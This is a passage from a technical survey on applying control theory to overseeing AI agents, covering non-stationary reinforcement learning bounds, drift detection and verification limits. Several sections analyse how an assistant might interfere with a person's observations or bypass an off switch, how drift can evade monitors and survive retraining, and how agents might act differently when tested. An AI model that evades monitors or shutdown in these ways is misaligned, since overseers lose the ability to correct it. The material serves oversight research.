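A *sliding window* discards the oldest round each time a new one arrives, which avoids starting again from nothing. *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner, 2019) gave the first regret bound based on total variation for MDPs whose rewards and transitions both change. According to Fei and colleagues, its method uses restarts and reaches the V^(1/3) T^(2/3) rate. The sliding-window method in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) has a weaker general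 rate of V^(1/4) T^(3/4). For V = 1 and T = 10,000, the weaker rate roughly doubles the average loss, to 0.1.

A sliding window mixes data from different dynamics. A planner that relies on the mixture can greatly overestimate how much its starting state matters, so the 2020 method widens its margins of error. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning under General Function Approximation* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2023) uses a sliding window for problems with too many states to list, and its margins include the amount of drift within the window.

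Each step in a run without episodes has a best long-run average reward, which is the most a policy could earn per step if that step's rewards and transitions lasted forever. The paper compares the 2020 method's total reward with the sum of these averages. It notes that this sum generally differs from the most that any policy could earn in the changing system.

Fei and colleagues measure drift by how much the best policy changes from one episode to the next. This can be a better measure, since doubling every reward changes the objective without changing what the controller should do. The rewards can change arbitrarily, but the controller must learn the whole reward function after each episode, the transitions must stay fixed, and the designer must know a limit on the drift in advance.

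### Adapting without knowing how fast the objective drifts

The right restart interval depends on V, which the designer rarely knows. The designer can try several settings and learn which works best. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) does this with about ln T settings for a run of T steps, or ten when T is 10,000. In *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, Wei and Luo (2021) argue that this approach adds unnecessary regret. Their method, MASTER, instead tests for changes and restarts when it finds one.

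MASTER builds on an ordinary learning algorithm that forecasts the best achievable reward at each round. In a fixed environment, the forecast is at least as high as the true optimum, and the average difference between the forecasts and the rewards received shrinks as the algorithm learns. A change in the environment can break either property.

If the policy in use gets worse, rewards fall well below the forecasts, which is easy to detect. MASTER restarts when the average shortfall exceeds a set margin.

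If a policy that used to be poor becomes the best, the controller may not notice because it has almost stopped trying that policy. MASTER therefore starts fresh copies of the algorithm at random times. It varies their lengths because short copies detect large changes quickly, while long copies can detect small ones. When copies overlap, the one with the shortest scheduled length chooses the policy and the others pause. In a block of 1,024 rounds, for example, MASTER might start a new copy at the beginning of each 16-round stretch with probability 1/8, for about eight copies in total. If a copy earns clearly more than the lowest forecast so far in the block, the environment must have improved, and MASTER restarts.

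Let L be one more than the number of rounds at which the environment changes. For most of the settings that Wei and Luo consider, MASTER's dynamic regret is of order

min{ √(LT), V^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T }

up to logarithmic factors, without knowing L or V. No method can do much better in general, even if it knows both. The first term is useful for rare jumps. With L = 10 and T = 10,000, it is 316, whereas restarts at fixed intervals and sliding windows of fixed size reach only L^(1/3) T^(2/3), or 1,000. The second term suits slow drift, where the environment changes at every round but only slightly. In runs without episodes, MASTER also has to know a limit on how long the controller needs to travel between states, or else L or V. Otherwise its regret includes an additional term of order T^(3/4).

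The constants in Wei and Luo's algorithm are a serious practical problem. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the margins are above 20 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither test can trigger a restart. The shortfall test could trigger only in a run of roughly 100 million rounds or more. An engineer could choose smaller margins, but the proof would no longer apply.

More recently, Zhang (2026) showed in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* that a controller can still do worse when it doesn't know the budget. The paper studies problems without states, in which the controller repeatedly chooses among A actions. Even when rewards have little noise, the controller must keep checking actions that may have improved while it wasn't using them. A policy designed for a known budget can schedule these checks efficiently, but Zhang proves that a single policy that tries to match the best rate for every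 budget incurs a loss of order at least (T/A)^(1/4). This is consistent with Wei and Luo, whose rates are for the worst case and don't rule out better ones when there is little noise.

### When the state is hidden and the system changes

A hidden state makes changes harder to detect. Suppose the two-mode agent's monitor starts raising alarms on 60% of steps instead of 10%. The agent may have slipped off-goal, or the monitor may have changed and now raise false alarms at that rate. The alarms look the same in both cases, but a reset helps only in the first. The controller can tell the two apart by watching the monitor just after a reset, but it has to keep repeating this test if the monitor can change.

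Researchers have recognised this gap since at least 2012, when *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* listed partly observed states and changing dynamics among its open questions. *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) still lists both as challenges for linear systems with several controllers.

Two results from 2026 come close to covering this case. One is Arora's *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, which proves policy regret of order √T when the state is hidden, the dynamics are unknown and an opponent reacts to the controller. The controller keeps a policy until the data contradict the model behind it. The opponent's memory must be limited or fade with time, which excludes the permanently uncooperative agent. The dynamics must also be learnable from data collected throughout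 the run, so the result does not cover dynamics that drift on their own.

*Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies a hidden state with linear dynamics that the controller's actions influence, where rewards depend on both the state and the action. It improves the regret from order T^(2/3) to √T. But the state's dynamics are fixed, and regret is measured against the best sequence of actions chosen in advance, which can't respond to observations.

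The table summarises which combinations have a proved bound, with constants and logarithmic factors omitted.

| State | Dynamics | Objective | Comparison | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, linear system | fixed, known | any convex costs | best fixed linear rule | √T |
| Visible, linear system with Gaussian noise | fixed, unknown | any convex costs | best fixed linear rule | √T |
| Hidden, linear system | fixed, known | any convex costs, revealed after each action | best fixed linear dynamic controller | √T |
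| Hidden, linear system | fixed, unknown | any convex costs, revealed after each action | best fixed linear dynamic controller | T^(2/3) |
| Visible, finite MDP with episodes | unknown, drifting | drifting | best policy for each round | V^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T |
| Hidden, game | fixed, unknown | depends on an opponent with limited memory | policy regret | √T |
| Hidden, general POMDP | unknown, drifting | drifting | best policy for each round | no general bound known |

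As of October 2026, no variation-budget bound appears to exist for the last row. Brahmbhatt and colleagues mention, but do not build on, the separate adaptive control literature on linear systems with changing dynamics.

Wei and Luo's theorem does imply a bound for a restricted version of the last row. Their framework requires only a list of policies and a noisy reward for the policy used in each round, so it doesn't matter whether the state is hidden. Suppose that the work comes in separate episodes with the same starting conditions, and that the controller learns its total cost after each one. It can then treat N candidate policies as N actions in a problem without states. The dynamic regret against the best candidate for each episode is of order

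(NV)^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √(NT)

or √(NLT) if that is smaller. With ten candidates, V = 1 and 10,000 episodes, the average loss is about 0.13 per episode on a scale from 0 to 1, with constants ignored.

The number of policies limits this approach. For the two-mode agent, 256 rules can choose between running and resetting based on the last three monitor signals, and the average loss for that list is 0.45. With four signals, the number of rules rises to 65,536 and the bound guarantees nothing. A designer would therefore have to supply a short list of good candidates. The theorem also assumes that all changes in the environment are fixed in advance, so it does not hold if the controller's actions in one episode alter the agent's goal or people's standard in the next.

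## Checking whether a guarantee applies to a real agent

A guarantee about control holds only if its assumptions do. Anyone deciding whether to trust such a guarantee for a real agent needs to know its assumptions and what evidence would show that any of them is false.

| Guarantee | Main assumption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost (LQG control) | The system is linear, and the engineer knows its matrices and noise | Forecast errors are correlated or too large, or a test push has an unexpected effect |
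| Lowest expected cost (planning over beliefs) | The transition and observation probabilities are right | Alarms follow at different rates after histories that give the same belief |
| Few false alarms (Shiryaev's rule) | Readings are independent given the time of the slip, and the slip rate is known | Inspections find too many on-goal agents among those declared off-goal |
| Limited average drift (behavioural contracts) | Recovery grows in proportion to drift | Doubling the strength of recovery does not halve the average drift |
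| Regret of order √T (online linear control) | The agent always responds to pushes in the same way | The same test push has a different effect later in the run |
| Low dynamic regret (restarts, MASTER) | The environment changes independently of the controller's actions | Changes are more common after some randomly chosen actions than after others |
| Low probability of harm (chance constraints) | The model has the right probability of harm in every hidden state | Harm occurs more often than the limit allows |

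Logs of normal operation are rarely enough for these tests. If a controller always resets the agent after two alarms, its logs don't show what the agent would have done without a reset. The evaluator usually has to intervene by applying test disturbances, choosing actions at random or inspecting the agent at random times.

Passing a test is also weaker evidence than failing one. To be 95% confident that harm occurs in at most 0.1% of runs, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs without harm, and those runs must represent how people will use the agent.

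### Testing each stage of an agent's decisions

In *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, Dixon (2026) proposes testing an AI agent as a POMDP. The agent turns observations into beliefs, beliefs into forecasts and forecasts into actions, which produce some utility. A validator tests each stage separately, which can reveal whether a bad result came from a wrong belief or from a bad decision based on a correct one.

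Dixon's test case is an agent that manages investments. Once a month, a language model receives a summary of market and economic data and its previous belief, and assigns probabilities to five hidden states of the economy. The language model therefore acts as a filter. Other parts of the agent turn these probabilities into return forecasts and choose a portfolio. The data cover seven US stocks, a gold fund and a US government bond fund from June 2024 to June 2026, with 18 decision periods.

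Nobody observes the true state of the economy, so Dixon labelled each period afterwards, based on the returns that followed.

| Hidden state | Average probability from the model | Share of periods with this label |
|---|---|---|
| AI boom | 7% | 28% |
| Soft landing | 8% | 22% |
| Inflation shock | 17% | 17% |
| Recession | 14% | 0% |
| Crisis | 55% | 33% |

The differences for AI boom and soft landing are statistically significant at the 5% level. With only 18 periods, the others could be due to chance, and Dixon treats all these tests as exploratory. The matching averages for inflation shocks, which Dixon describes as almost perfect calibration, do not show that the probability rose at the right times. A model that gave this state a probability of 1/6 in every period would match just as well.

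The Brier score is a stricter measure. It adds up the squared differences between the five probabilities and the outcome, which counts as 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. Dixon's figures for the five states add up to 0.96. Giving every state a probability of 20% in every period would have scored 0.80, so by these labels the model's beliefs were less accurate than an uninformed guess.

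The agent's portfolio nevertheless had the highest Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to volatility, at 1.68, compared with 1.26 for equal shares of every asset. Removing the beliefs, leaving only market data, reduced it to 1.60, which Dixon takes as evidence that the beliefs contribute to good decisions. But a Sharpe ratio measured over a year and a half has a standard error of about 0.8, so both differences could easily be due to chance. If the differences are real, either the labels are a poor measure of the hidden states or the good results did not come from accurate beliefs. Evaluating only the returns would not have revealed this problem, which is a good reason to test the stages separately.

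In Dixon's model, the agent's actions do not affect the next state of the economy. That is reasonable for a small investor, who cannot cause a recession. It is much less safe to assume that attempts to correct an AI agent do not affect its goal and behaviour. In the two-mode agent model, a reset can change the mode, but slips and alarms are still noise, with probabilities that do not depend on what the controller plans to do. This is probably the most doubtful assumption for a capable agent.

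### Two controllers with different information

Witsenhausen's counterexample from 1968 shows how much can change when a second decision-maker takes the place of noise. A state x starts at a random value from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and, in a common version, variance 25. Two controllers then act in turn:

1. The first sees x exactly and can push it, at a cost of 0.04 times the square of the push.
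2. The second sees the resulting state only through a measurement with an error of variance 1, and can push for free.

The final cost is the square of the remaining state. Both controllers are chosen to minimize the expected total cost. The problem meets the conditions of LQG control, except that it has two controllers with different information.

If both controllers use linear rules, they cannot do better than an expected cost of 0.96. The first controller could leave everything to the second, whose measurement error would make the expected cost 25/26, or about 0.96. It could instead cancel the whole state, for an expected cost of 0.04 × 25 = 1. The best linear compromise is hardly better than the first option.

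A nonlinear rule can achieve about a fifth of the best linear cost. Suppose the first controller pushes the state to the nearest multiple of 7. The average squared push is 49/12, which contributes 0.16 to the cost. The second controller rounds its measurement to the nearest multiple of 7 and cancels that amount. It makes a mistake only if the measurement error is larger than 3.5, which happens about once in 2,100 runs and adds 0.02. The total is about 0.19.

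The first controller's push moves the state to a value that the second controller can identify easily, so the push serves partly to convey information. The separation principle fails because the first controller's rule affects how precisely the second can estimate the state. If the second controller also had the first's observation, it could cancel the state exactly and the total cost would be zero. An AI agent and its overseer are in a similar position when each has information the other lacks.

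### Agents that take their overseer into account

An agent may respond to its overseer's policy even when both want the same thing. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies a person and an AI assistant who share a reward function. Only the person knows the function's parameter θ, and each may see only part of the world. Finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-hard in general, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

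They call an action *observation-interfering* if it gives the person a less informative signal than another action with the same immediate reward and the same effect on the world. A signal is less informative than another if one could produce it from the other by adding noise, but not the reverse. The assistant can have an incentive to interfere in three situations:

- The assistant has private information, and interfering is a way to communicate it. This can happen even when both play optimally.
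- The person chooses whatever has the best immediate outcome. By interfering, the assistant can learn the person's preferences from the choice that follows. This incentive disappears if the person plays optimally or can tell the assistant about the preferences directly.
- The person makes more mistakes when given complete information, so the assistant withholds some of it to make the decision easier.

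Emmons and colleagues also prove that some optimal pair of policies involves no interference if one judges the assistant's policy as a whole instead of each action separately. If the person knows the assistant's policy, interference makes the person's beliefs less certain but leaves them calibrated. If an overseer is wrong about the agent's policy, the overseer's beliefs may not be calibrated. The model also keeps θ constant, so it does not cover drift.

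In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues study a simpler shutdown game. An assistant can act at once, wait for a person to approve or stop the action, or switch itself off. In their main example, the person wants to delete some files. The person knows the computer's operating system version, and the assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0 to both.

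| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person cannot tell which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person stops it. On version 2.0, running it is worth 2 on average, so the person approves. The expected value is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, legacy code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. The person approves modern code only on version 2.0, so modern code is worth 2.5 on average. The expected value rises to 1.75, the highest possible in this game.

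The optimal assistant thus bypasses the off switch half the time, even though it has the same objective as the person. As in Witsenhausen's problem, its actions carry information, because the person can now infer from a request for approval that the code is modern.

Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal if the assistant has no useful information beyond what the person has. But if the assistant still knows something useful that the person doesn't, giving the person more information can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, showing the person the full version number instead of only its first digit raises the expected value from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant stops asking about one of the two types of code. Letting the assistant send a limited number of messages can also make it wait less. If it can report everything it has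 seen, always waiting is optimal. In the file example, a single message about the type of code would be enough, and the expected value would rise to 2.

That message would also make the assistant ask for approval in all cases instead of half, without any change in its goal. An overseer who treats requests as noise with a fixed rate might mistake this for drift. An evaluator can test for such responses by assigning agents at random to different reset rules, telling each agent its rule, and comparing alarm rates before any reset has happened. If the agents do not respond to the rules, the rates should differ only by chance.

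The game has only one round, asking carries no penalty, and both players have the same payoffs. An agent with a different goal could have stronger reasons to avoid the switch.

### Drift that survives correction

A controller that repeatedly corrects the drift its monitor detects may be left mostly with drift that the monitor does not detect. This is a conjecture about real agents, but a small change to the two-mode agent shows how simple selection could produce the effect.

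Suppose that one slip in ten is quiet, meaning that the monitor keeps raising alarms at the on-goal rate of 0.1 instead of 0.6, and that the controller resets the agent at every alarm. An ordinary slip leads to an average of 0.67 off-goal steps, and a quiet one to nine. Quiet slips therefore account for 60% of the time the agent spends off-goal. A controller whose model treats every slip as ordinary would predict that the agent is off-goal 1.3% of the time, when the true figure is 2.9%. About 500 inspections at random times would usually reveal the difference, but inspections made only after alarms would miss most of the quiet drift.

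The effect could be stronger if the agent learns. When developers retrain or select agents based on the monitor's verdicts, they favour any change that lowers the alarm rate, whether or not it restores the goal. The controller's earlier measurements of the alarm rate would then no longer apply.

Agents that modify themselves raise a similar problem. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that such an agent's policy produces the data and the evaluator for its next update, which violates the assumption behind most guarantees in learning theory. Sengupta's proposed architecture freezes the base model and confines self-modification to a small adapter and the software around the model. This limits how much of the system can change between evaluations.

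### Why no method can certify every agent

Nayebi (2025) proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever stop being *corrigible*, meaning open to shutdown and correction. The result assumes no limit on how long the agent runs. The proof resembles those for the undecidability of planning. For any computer program, one can build an agent that does nothing until the program halts and then does something forbidden. An algorithm that could certify every agent could therefore also decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

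If a deterministic agent is going to misbehave, running it for long enough will show this, but no finite run proves that it never will. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers methods that may give no answer for some agents but must never certify an unsafe one. If at least one machine is dangerous and at least one harmless machine is complex enough to encode the halting problem, every such method still fails to certify some agent that is safe on a given input. These results rule out a single method that works for all agents, but they do not prevent someone from proving that a particular agent is safe.

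Nayebi also describes an exception. If the verifier checks only a limited number of steps (a finite horizon), a randomised algorithm can decide safety in polynomial time, even if privacy rules add noise to its data. Nayebi defines safety as a probability of exactly zero that the agent misbehaves within the horizon, but the result holds only if the verifier tolerates a small risk. Suppose an agent guesses a solution to a hard puzzle at random and misbehaves only if the guess is right. Deciding whether the probability is exactly zero would require deciding whether the puzzle has a solution, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for that in general. Sampling can show only that the probability is likely to be below some limit, as with the 3,000 runs above.

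Nayebi's other approach is to design the agent to be corrigible from the start. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores. In decreasing order of weight, they reward waiting for approval, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for a failure to wait. In a single round of the off-switch game, this agent always waits. Nayebi's version of the game lets the assistant send messages, so in the file example it could truthfully report the type of code and still reach the highest value of 2.

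A second theorem extends this to several rounds and to agents that have learned the scores imperfectly, but its conditions are very restrictive. In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, each of three safety margins must be larger than 2γB/(1 − γ), where B is the largest possible weighted sum of the scores. One of these margins cannot exceed the fourth weight, and B is more than four times that weight because the first three weights are larger. The condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means an average run of about 1.1 steps. The permitted probability of failure also grows at least ninefold with each additional round. The theorem therefore offers almost no assurance for an agent that plans over many steps.

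### What an agent's own record cannot show

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what oversight needs from outside the system. It defines an *anchor* as any point where outside information or a human-authorised standard enters the system. The paper, which calls itself a perspective, is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed and presents no new experimental data.

Its theorem is another undecidability result. It assumes the following:

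- The systems are deterministic, have finite descriptions and complete every step, and their environment is fixed.
- Their memory and running time have no limit.
- For every computer program, the class of systems includes one that simulates the program and switches to another goal if the program halts.
- The certifier is an algorithm that must give a correct yes-or-no answer for every system in the class.

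Under these assumptions, no certifier can decide, for every system, whether it will keep a fixed goal forever. Li and colleagues note that an algorithm can check any fixed number of steps by simulation. The theorem also does not cover certifiers that may decline to answer, restricted classes of systems, or controllers that change what the system does later.

A separate proposition is more relevant to everyday monitoring and does not depend on an unlimited future. It assumes that two possible runs leave exactly the same internal record, although the system has drifted from its goal in only one of them, and that the monitor's verdict depends only on that record and on fixed settings. The monitor then gives the same verdict for both runs, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help.

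Suppose a coding agent has to update one service and reaches it through an alias. If someone has redirected the alias to another service that gives identical responses, the agent's record looks the same as it would after a correct update. An objective that fails the observability test poses the same difficulty. The evaluator has to show that a correct run and an incorrect run could produce the same record in the actual deployment, because this does not follow from the fact that people set the goal.

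Neither result shows that the missing information must come from a person. In the alias example, a reliable automated identity check would be enough. Li and colleagues base the need for human judgement on a normative claim about who has the authority to set and change the goal. They acknowledge that their theorem does not show that people could certify what algorithms cannot.

### How far apart to place the checks

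Li and colleagues also give a model for spacing checks. They divide a task into units, such as one cycle of editing, testing and retrying by a coding agent. If each unit is correct with probability at least p, given that all earlier ones were, then L units in a row are all correct with probability at least pᴸ. To keep this above a target τ, the longest permitted stretch between checks is

L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

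With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, L* is 13 steps. For the two-mode agent without resets, p is 0.98, and a target of τ = 0.9 gives an L* of 5 steps. The formula leaves out the costs of checking and of errors, which determined the seven-step reset schedule.

Suppose next that each check leaves correct work unchanged and corrects faulty work with probability at least 0.99. In a task of 100 units with p = 0.95 and a check after every 13 units, the probability that at least one of the eight checks leaves an error in place is at most 3.83%. With a single check at the end, it is at most 0.994%. The first figure includes errors that a later check might repair, so, as Li and colleagues point out, the two bounds cannot show which schedule is better.

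The comparison also assumes that a check is equally reliable after 100 units and after 13. If a single check at the end corrected only 90% of faulty work, its bound would rise to 9.9%. Frequent checks can also stop an irreversible action or keep the agent from building on an error, benefits that these bounds don't include.

An evaluator has to measure both probabilities. At 95% confidence, it takes 59 correct units in a row to support p = 0.95, and 299 successful corrections in a row to support 0.99 for the checks. The value of p must also hold after every possible history. This is doubtful for language-model agents, because some drift after they inherit a record of drift.

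Human checks may fall well short of 99%. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. People also sometimes changed correct answers to wrong ones, which violates the assumption that checks leave correct work unchanged.

### Is control theory suited to AI agents?

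In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that control theory should be central to AI alignment. Perrier says much alignment research consists of observations about specific models, which are hard to compare or generalise, while control theory requires explicit models and can provide guarantees. Perrier also proposes a stack of ten layers, from physical hardware to society, each with its own states, measurements and possible interventions. Researchers could use it to find out how methods interact, for example whether poor training data at one layer undermines a safety filter at another.

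Critics object that nobody has an adequate state model of a large AI system. Such systems have billions of parameters, respond nonlinearly and behave in ways their designers did not predict. Perrier replies that stochastic and robust control exist to deal with uncertainty, and that even approximate models can provide useful bounds. An approximate model can do this when the modeller can specify how wrong it might be. A robust guarantee holds only if the true system is among those the modeller allowed for, and it is unclear how anyone would establish this for a language model whose behaviour depends on the text of a long conversation.

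Perrier's own example illustrates the problem. The state is a vector w of n model parameters, which a training process adjusts:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

The controller measures a single number, such as a toxicity score, that equals a weighted sum of the parameters plus noise. Perrier concludes that the separation principle makes a Kalman filter and an LQG controller jointly optimal. But A is the identity matrix here, so C, CA and all later rows are the same, and the matrix in the observability test has rank 1 however many parameters there are. If there are two or more parameters and the noise affects each one independently, uncertainty about the combinations that the score does not measure grows without limit, so the constant-gain filter that the example relies on does not exist. If the cost also penalises those combinations, no policy can keep the cost per step bounded. The method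 would still work if the cost depended only on the measured score and the size of the updates.

A critic could take this as evidence that the theory's assumptions fail even in a simple model of training. It also supports part of Perrier's case, because the model is explicit enough for anyone to find the error with a short calculation.

Another objection is that agents may act strategically. For this, Perrier turns to dynamic game theory, in which each system chooses the best policy given the other's. Finding an equilibrium involves solving two linked partial differential equations, which Perrier acknowledges may be intractable. The equations also contain both systems' objectives, and the controller does not know a drifting agent's objective. Worst-case methods such as H∞ control can be used without knowing the agent's objective, but they limit losses only in proportion to the size of the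 disturbances, so an agent that can cause large disturbances can still cause large losses.

Critics also point out that people cannot state their values precisely, and that a system optimising an imprecise objective may exploit the gaps. Perrier answers that every method based on optimisation has this problem, and that worst-case methods can account for some attempts at exploitation. This is a fair comparison with other methods, but it does not make a guarantee about the wrong objective any more useful.

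These objections matter less for guarantees that depend on only a few measurable quantities. To decide whether to inspect an agent before an irreversible action, a controller needs to know how often the agent is off-goal, how much damage it could do and how often the inspection fails. The controller can estimate both frequencies by testing agents whose condition it has established independently, without modelling their internal state. Strategic behaviour could still make these estimates wrong, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in use.
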